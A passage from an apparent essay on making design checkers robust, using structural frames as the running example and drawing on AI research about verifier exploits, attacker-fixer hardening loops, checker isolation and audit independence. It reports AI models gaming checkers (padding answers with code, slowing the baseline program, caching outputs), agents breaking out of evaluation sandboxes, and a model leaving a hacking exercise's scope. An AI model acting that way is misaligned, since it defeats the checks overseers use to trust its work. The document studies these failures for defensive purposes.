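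A margin can't make up for a missing rule. If a checker applies the smoke-detector limit to heat detectors, as in the earlier example, tightening that limit by a fifth would still let a heat detector cover twice the permitted area. Certifying slightly larger pixel changes than necessary would probably stop Jia and Rinard's attack on neural-network verifiers, which relied on images at the very edge of certification, but it would not stop the hidden switch that Zombori and colleagues built, because that switch made the verdict wrong for every image.

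### Fuzzing a checker before use

Fuzzing means giving software many unusual or faulty inputs to see which ones it mishandles. An engineer could take a sound frame, remove the steel from one beam or enter a length in the wrong unit, and see whether the checker rejects the altered design.

Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, fuzzed three small checkers containing common bugs. They accepted 83% of wrong arithmetic answers, 87% of faulty commands to other software, and 56% of faulty short programs. Ray then added fixes one at a time. The arithmetic checker had accepted any response whose first number was right, and requiring a clearly marked final answer cut its false acceptance rate to 23%. Adding a test for contradictory answers did not lower the rate further, but stricter number matching reduced it to zero. Ray chose both the bugs and the faulty inputs, so the zero rate applies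 only to inputs of those kinds.

A checker can also do well in such a test without detecting any faults. One existing tool, jsonschema, rejected all 80 faulty commands, but only because it couldn't read any of them. An owner should therefore also count how many inputs the checker could read and how many correct ones it accepted.

Rajan tried a related method on programs that grade scientific work, corrupting the correct output for each of 40 tasks in known ways and running the grader again. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One passed a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large, and another passed a table in which the most important entries were not numbers. Language models told to attack these graders had not beaten any of the five. An engineer could test a compliance checker in the same way by taking a frame that only just complies and dividing all its steel areas by 1.34.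 If the frame still passes, the checker is too loose.

### One exploit and one patch

Tests of this kind catch only the failures their designers anticipate, as Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) point out about their own checker in *Gaia2*. Gaia2 is a set of tasks for language models on a simulated phone, such as answering email or updating a calendar. The checker compares each change the model makes with a reference solution, and a language model judges free text such as messages.

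Froger and colleagues discovered one exploit when they used the checker's verdicts to train a model. In tasks that only required finding information, the checker evaluated only the model's final message. The model learned to fill this message with increasingly complicated code. The checker failed to process the code correctly and accepted messages that contained no answer.

They added a general check on message style, and the exploit did not return in later experiments. The repair was quick because the exploit was easy to recognise once someone read the messages. This single success doesn't show how well the checker would work in longer training or with a more capable model.

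### Automatic attackers and fixers

Several groups now search for exploits before training or testing begins. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, divided the work among three language-model agents. An attacker tries to pass the checker without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the checker to reject the exploit, and a solver then attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the repair only if the solver passes, and then the attacker tries again.

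Access to the checker's code helped the attacker find less obvious errors. In KernelBench, a model has to speed up a program for graphics processors, and its score is the original program's running time divided by the new one's. The attacker slowed down the original program instead, which gave a reported speedup of 93,862 times.

A fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, ran the loop. Zhong and colleagues then attacked the repaired KernelBench checker with stronger models that could not read its code. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 76% to 0%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from 61% to 0%. But the loop's final checker also rejected every honest solution from both models. To save time, Zhong and colleagues had used one fixed reference solution in place of the solver. That solution never used a standard function that most honest programs need, so it still passed after the repairs had blocked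 the function. They had to relax two of the repairs. The checker then accepted 98% and 92% of the two models' honest solutions and still stopped the attacks.

On 77 more varied command-line tasks from Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell only from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%. In one task, new tests rejected programs that solved the problem with a slightly different mathematical method. Another task couldn't be repaired because it required overwriting a file several times before deleting it, and the checker couldn't distinguish this from an ordinary deletion afterwards.

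Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) improved the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved the checker to a separate environment that received only the finished work, then ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair with a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna. The table gives the results for a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Attempts by Claude Opus 5 | Original checker | Separate checker | Separate and repaired checker |
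|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with no extra information | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacks with a list of published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacks with the checker's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Honest attempts kept passing because every repair had to accept a set of known good solutions and let a new honest attempt succeed. When Zeng and colleagues removed these safeguards, the success rate of attacks with the checker's code fell slightly to 57.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

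Repeated rounds also worked better than a single large repair. In one task, the attacker disabled a library function that the tests used to compare numbers. The fixer replaced it with a new function, but the attacker overwrote that too, so the fixer had to write the comparisons directly into the tests. When the fixer instead made one repair after seeing up to 15 attacks on the unrepaired checker, the repair left the library function in place, and Opus 5 still beat the checker in all three attempts.

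People can do the same work by hand. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, attacked their own checkers for long programming tasks. In one attack on a cryptography task, a program stored its outputs and returned them when the same input was repeated. This gave a speedup of 194 times, compared with 38 for the reference solution. The checker now changes the input slightly on every timed run.

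### Repairs that reject correct work

Repairing a checker can do more harm than leaving the fault in place. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known wrong patches, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) rejected the correct solution. One test required a function to decode special characters, when the function's job is to encode them. A generator trained with these tests would lose its reward for correct work.

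Asking another language model to review the repairs didn't solve the problem. In one set of repairs, the reviewer reported that the new tests had fixed seven of eight faulty tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, they had fixed only one.

The remedy is to run each new test on a correct solution and the wrong one it targets, and keep it only if the first passes and the second fails. With this rule, Rajan found working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in a public set of training data. A building authority could similarly run every new rule on a library of sound frames and on the frame that exposed the fault. The library should include unusual sound frames, since a faulty rule is most likely to reject those. It is less clear whether such repairs also improve a trained generator, because Zhang's much stricter tests made almost no difference to the models trained on them.

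### Adding a second checker

An owner might instead require every frame to pass two checkers. If each wrongly accepts 1% of violating frames and their errors are independent, both will accept one violating frame in 10,000. In the cost example, this would reduce the chance that the cheapest of 10,000 accepted frames is in violation from over 99% to about 6%. But if half of the first checker's false acceptances also pass the second, the chance would still be about 94%.

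In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment on whether independently written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for a missile-defence problem from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

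Separate teams can make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Two structural checkers may also make the same mistakes because they apply the same code clause, assume the same rigid joints or use the same commercial solver. A second program from a different company would catch many ordinary bugs in the first, but probably not a fault in the clause itself. Catching that fault requires a check based on different assumptions, such as a test with recorded earthquakes. Each extra checker also adds false rejections. If each of two checkers rejects 5% of sound frames, together they can reject up to 10%.

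### Does repairing a checker ever finish?

The Qwen Team argues in *The Verification Horizon* that no fixed checker can remain effective as generators improve, so developers must keep rebuilding the checker. They call exploitation an inevitable result of sustained optimisation, not a bug that one patch can fix.

They followed this advice in their own training. A monitor checked the model's actions and penalised known shortcuts, and after each stage of training a reviewing agent looked for new shortcuts to add to the list. Averaged over three sets of software tasks, passes that relied on a listed shortcut fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, and other passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. These figures may be too favourable because the same monitor both penalised and counted the shortcuts, so it would count a pass that used an unrecognised shortcut among the other passes.

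The Qwen Team also cites Rice's theorem, which shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves in a given way. A checker can still avoid accepting bad programs by rejecting every program it can't prove correct, although it will then reject some good ones too. The theorem also applies to programs rather than concrete frames.

The best argument for repairing the checker is that a good repair works against every later generator. The filter that prevents checkerboards in topology optimisation works regardless of how capable the optimiser is. The KernelBench repairs came from a weak model but stopped two stronger ones. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, Opus 5's success rate with the checker's code was lower at every measured stage of repair.

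That success rate fell by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds but by only about 10 in the last ten. Even if the later pace continued, the rate would take more than 60 further rounds to reach zero. Repairs by people also miss faults. After engineers spent 404 hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, Rajan could still exploit 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version. Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that a stronger attacker finds more faults in the same tests.

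A loop may also stop too early. Zhong and colleagues' loop treats a checker as robust once the attacker has failed three times in a row. If the attacker has a 10% chance of finding an exploit on each independent attempt, it will miss that exploit three times in a row about 73% of the time. A generator in training may make 100,000 attempts, so it could still find the exploit.

The two sides disagree less if the attacker is specified. On a narrow task, a given attacker that can't read the checker may run out of exploits. Zeng and colleagues' repairs to KernelBench cut Opus 5's success rate to 0% when it couldn't read the checker, but it still succeeded in 81% of attempts when it had the checker's code. None of these experiments cut the success rate to zero for a strong attacker that could read the checker. The Qwen Team's claim is therefore the safer assumption for now, although nobody has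 shown that it holds for every kind of checker.

For a structural checker, an attacker-and-fixer loop also needs a way to recognise bad designs that the checker accepts. In coding, a reference solution or a language model can often do this. If the loop tests frames only with the checker's own physical model, neither the attacker nor the fixer will detect a frame that exploits an error in that model. The loop would need a more accurate simulation or a physical test, and the owner would have to rerun the loop whenever the generator changes.

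## What separating the designer from the checker prevents

Repairs make a checker harder to fool, but nobody has yet repaired one so well that a strong attacker with its code can't beat it. An owner might therefore try to limit what the designer knows. The argument for doing so has three steps:

1. A designer that knows nothing about regulations, inspectors or institutions can't plan to deceive them.
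2. A designer won't do what it can't plan.
3. The owner can therefore trust an external checker's verdict on its designs.

Ignorance plausibly prevents planned deception, but it is hard to make a designer this ignorant. The brief for an office building contains floor loads, door widths and fire exits, which reveal a lot about the people who will use the building and the rules that protect them. A general-purpose language model also already has much of this knowledge before it reads the brief.

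A designer can exploit a checker even if it can't plan to. The optimisers that produced checkerboards had no information about engineers. In the earlier cost example, the cheapest of 10,000 accepted frames is almost always non-compliant, and this result doesn't depend on whether the generator has any information about the checker.

False acceptances can even become more common when the generator doesn't know the code. Suppose it produces compliant frames only 30% of the time, down from 90% when it knew the code. With the earlier checker, which is right 99% of the time, the share of violators among accepted frames rises from 0.11% to 2.3%. The real drop in compliance may be smaller, because a designer that knows physics will still get many frames right.

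The argument also depends on the assumption that a verdict is wrong only when someone has deceived the checker. A checker that never tests diagonal wind will pass a frame that is unsound only in diagonal wind, even if an honest engineer designed it.

### An audit that played no part in the design

A better argument for separation is that it makes an acceptance stronger evidence to the owner that a design is good. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. People first test it on invented city data and examine its proposals, which look reasonable and come with supporting figures. If the system used only knowledge of transport, a proposal that looks good is probably good, but if it also used a model of what people approve of, the proposal may look good because the system fitted it to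 its reviewers.

Suppose two generators each produce 1,000 frames, half of them sound, and a reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones. The first generator models only physics, and the reviewer wrongly accepts 10% of its unsound frames. The second also models the reviewer accurately, and it presents its unsound frames so well that 80% of them pass. The reviewer accepts 450 sound and 50 unsound frames from the first generator, so 90% of the accepted frames are sound. The reviewer accepts 450 sound and 400 unsound frames from the second, so only 53% are sound.

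Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The more the system's outputs reveal about its auditors' judgement, the less independent the audit is. But a frame and an accurate verdict on it also share information, since both depend on whether the frame is sound, so the harm comes specifically from information about the auditors' mistakes.

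If a check played no part in producing a frame, the search can't have fitted the frame to that check's errors. This applies to a physics engine as well as to a human reviewer, and it doesn't require a designer that intends to deceive anyone. But a designer and a checker can make the same mistake without any contact, for example if both assume rigid joints.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their case decisive, and they accept that avoiding models of people makes it harder to specify useful tasks and may reduce performance. These drawbacks are probably smaller for a concrete frame than for most tasks, because physics and a price list define much of the problem.

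### Why feedback ends the independence

An audit stays independent only while its result doesn't influence later designs. If reviewers reject a flawed transit plan, repair the system that produced it and try again, the process starts to favour plans that get past them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers, partly because it acts less often. That may not hold for a design generator, since an automated checker can reject thousands of designs in an afternoon.

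*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, an essay about training AI systems to have the intended goals, gives a numerical example that also applies to design generators. Suppose 90% of the available training methods produce an unreliable generator, and a test passes 90% of reliable generators and 10% of unreliable ones. The developer tries one method after another, applies the test only at the end of each training run, and keeps the first generator that passes. By Bayes' rule, that generator has a 50% chance of being reliable.

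The developer could instead use the test during training, penalising a generator that fails it. The essay assumes that every unreliable generator is only a small change away from one that passes. Training would then probably make that change, so the generator would pass but still be reliable only about 10% of the time.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is a guess about how training behaves. In Zhang's experiment, training on weak tests produced no detectable growth in exploitation, so training doesn't always find the small change. The final test can also be of little use. In the essay's own example, if only 1% of generators are reliable and they pass twice as often as the others, a generator that passes has a 2% chance of being reliable. A reader added that training methods may tend to succeed or fail together, which would make trying another one less useful.

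A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are better held in reserve and others used in training. Jiang and colleagues' clear-span clause belongs in the search, because more buildings passed every check once it was added. An owner with several checks should probably use the most accurate ones during the search, but needs to keep at least one out of it, preferably one based on different assumptions, to be able to measure the result.

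### How verdicts teach the code

Feedback also lets a designer that doesn't know the code learn its rules. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have studied how to recover unstated rules from examples, a field called constraint acquisition. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026) distinguishes passive methods, which learn from labelled examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions, from active methods, which question a person who knows the problem but can't state the rules. A designer that submits frames and receives verdicts can learn much as an active method does, with the checker in place of the person.

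A designer may need very few answers from the checker to locate a limit. In Jiang and colleagues' column search, six yes-or-no answers are enough to find the narrowest passing column. If a code had 20 limits of this kind and the designer could test each one separately, 120 answers would locate them all.

Rules that involve many choices at once can be much harder to learn. *Partial Queries for Constraint Acquisition* (Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues, 2020) reports that the number of complete examples a learner must ask about can grow exponentially with the number of choices. If the learner can also ask about parts of an example, the number of questions grows only polynomially. The paper's algorithm finds a rule that a rejected example breaks, using a number of questions that grows only logarithmically with the example's size. In the simplest case, where one beam out of 128 is at fault,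 a designer could identify it in seven steps by repeatedly submitting half of the remaining beams. An authority that lets designers check single beams or floors may therefore reveal its rules much faster than one that checks only complete frames.

Requiring complete frames gives less protection than the exponential figure suggests, because a generator needs only the rules that affect the cheapest frames, not the whole code.

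A firm could also use its rejected frames to teach a generator a code's constraints without giving it the code's text. *Constraining Generative Models for Engineering Design with Negative Data* (2023) describes generators that learn constraints from examples of invalid designs. Several engineering datasets already contain such examples, and many others come with a validity check that can produce them.

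A checker's verdicts reveal both the limits in the code and what the checker doesn't test. A generator can learn the limits without harm, since engineers know them too, but learning what goes untested is dangerous. If frames keep passing without the steel that resists diagonal wind, training for low cost will favour leaving that steel out.

A generator learns nothing about inspectors from a physics engine's verdicts, but it can learn about them if the developer also trains it on inspection results. Suppose inspectors mostly visit sites near the city centre, and the generator's input includes the address. Training will penalise missing steel mainly near the centre, so the generator may learn to leave it out elsewhere, even if it has no concept of an inspector.

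### What an isolated checker blocks

The owner can limit what the designer can access, regardless of what the designer knows. An isolated checker runs a clean copy of its code in a separate environment and receives only the finished design. This blocks most tampering, as in OWE-Bench, because the designer can't edit the rules or the records.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes isolation in the training of Beam, a language model with 501 billion parameters that made more than 100 million attempts at tasks over four weeks. For software tasks, Reflection tested Beam's patch in a separate environment so that changes Beam made to its own environment didn't carry over. Reflection also deleted later versions of each project from its history, since they could contain the official fix. In some command-line tasks, the model and the checker originally shared an environment,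 but Reflection separated them because the shared version was generally not robust to exploitation.

Isolation doesn't stop special-casing, because a patch that stores the expected answers passes just as easily in a separate environment. Reflection therefore used a language model as a judge to examine the patches that passed, and gave no credit for correctness to those judged to be exploits. It also updated the judge's instructions during the run as Beam discovered new exploits. The report doesn't compare exploitation rates with and without these measures, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

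In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, isolation alone more than halved the success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks, but it made little difference when the model had the checker's code.

An isolated building checker should recalculate whatever it can from the geometry, because the designer still controls any recorded values in its own file.

Isolation also fails if the designer can break out. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into outside systems, apparently to learn how the evaluation scored their work. Agents may be most likely to break out when a task has no permitted solution. Gray Swan, an outside evaluator, gave Beam a hacking exercise with a defined scope. Reflection reports that Beam left the scope in none of five attempts when the exercise could be solved within it, and in four of five when it couldn't. These samples are very small, but the pattern fits ImpossibleBench's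 results, where models cheated less if they could ask for a person to intervene.

### Three ways to give feedback on a frame

The owner must also decide how much feedback the designer gets from the checker. For the office frame, the owner could run the checker once at the end, return only a pass or fail after each attempt, or return a full report of the violations.

Suppose a generator designs frames for 100 sites, and 40 of its first drafts are sound. The checker accepts every sound frame and 5% of the unsound ones, so it accepts 40 sound and 3 unsound drafts and rejects 57. If the checker returns only pass or fail, the generator makes up to 14 more attempts at each of the 57 remaining sites. These sites are harder, so assume each new attempt has only a 10% chance of being sound. If the checker returns full reports, assume one revision is enough to pass. That revision corrects the real fault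 at 80% of the remaining sites and only the reported symptoms at the other 20%.

| Feedback | Sound frames accepted | Unsound frames accepted | Sites without a frame | Unsound share of accepted frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final check only | 40 | 3 | 57 | 7% |
| Pass or fail | 75 | 19 | 6 | 20% |
| Full reports | 86 | 14 | 0 | 14% |

An acceptance is most trustworthy when the checker runs only once, but then the owner has no frame for more than half of the sites. Full reports work better than pass-or-fail feedback here because most repairs fix the underlying fault. If more than about 30% of repairs corrected only the symptoms, full reports would produce a larger share of unsound frames than pass-or-fail feedback.

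The kind of check largely determines whether a repair fixes the design or only gets it past the checker. A report that a beam sags too much usually leads to a stiffer beam, but a list of failed wind directions may lead the designer to add strength only in those directions.

Using only a final check can be even worse than in this example, since none of Luo and colleagues' frames complied with the code until the designer received full reports. Such reports also include the code's limits, so the designer doesn't have to infer them from verdicts.

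Jiang and colleagues' experiments allow a rough comparison between partial and full feedback. Their own system uses only the list of limits a design broke, while the four general-purpose coding agents they compared it with could use every computed value and margin. All had the same limit of 15 evaluations. With GLM 5.2 Fast as the language model, the checking engine accepted 77% of their system's designs and between 69% and 87% of each agent's. About 35% of their system's accepted designs also passed every later check, compared with 34–39% for the agents. The extra detail seems to have made little difference to how reliable an acceptance was, although the systems also searched in different ways.

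An owner can give full reports more safely by restricting what the designer may change. Suppose the layout is fixed before the owner draws 200 secret conditions, and the designer can only choose among 45 column widths, so only 45 frames are possible. By the earlier bound on repeated submissions, there is at most a 0.16% chance that any of them passes despite failing in 5% of conditions, however detailed the reports are.

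The owner can also combine the arrangements by giving the designer full reports from one checker during the search and applying a different check at the end. Some finished frames will fail the final check, and the owner has to pay for the wasted work. If the owner sends those frames back for revision, the final check needs new conditions each time.

### Who answers for an accepted frame that fails

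Separating the designer from the checker can make it harder to say who is responsible when an accepted frame fails. The firm can point to the acceptance, and the authority can reply that it didn't design the frame. Full reports from the checker strengthen the firm's excuse, because the checker's instructions helped shape the design.

A person or an organisation has to compensate the victims of a collapse, because neither the generator nor the checker can. The firm decides how long its generator searches and keeps the savings, so it should remain liable for an unsound frame even after the checker accepts it. Otherwise the firm would profit from flaws the checker misses while the public bore the risk. The authority should answer for any faults it knew the checker had and did not fix.

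Someone also has to decide what happens to a frame that never passes. If Luo and colleagues' system hasn't found a compliant design after ten rounds, it continues with a warning and leaves the decision to the user. This is risky because they built its web interface for non-experts. Jiang and colleagues' system can instead report that the available changes aren't enough, which it did in 8–12% of its answers, depending on the language model. Returning no design is the safer default for an occupied building.

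After a failure, investigators need to know more than that the frame passed. Jiang and colleagues attach a certificate to each design that lists its margins under the building code, the earthquake and wind tests, and the rules on member proportions. The certificate would be more useful if it also recorded how many designs the generator had tried and what feedback it had received, because a narrow pass is weaker evidence after 10,000 attempts than after one.
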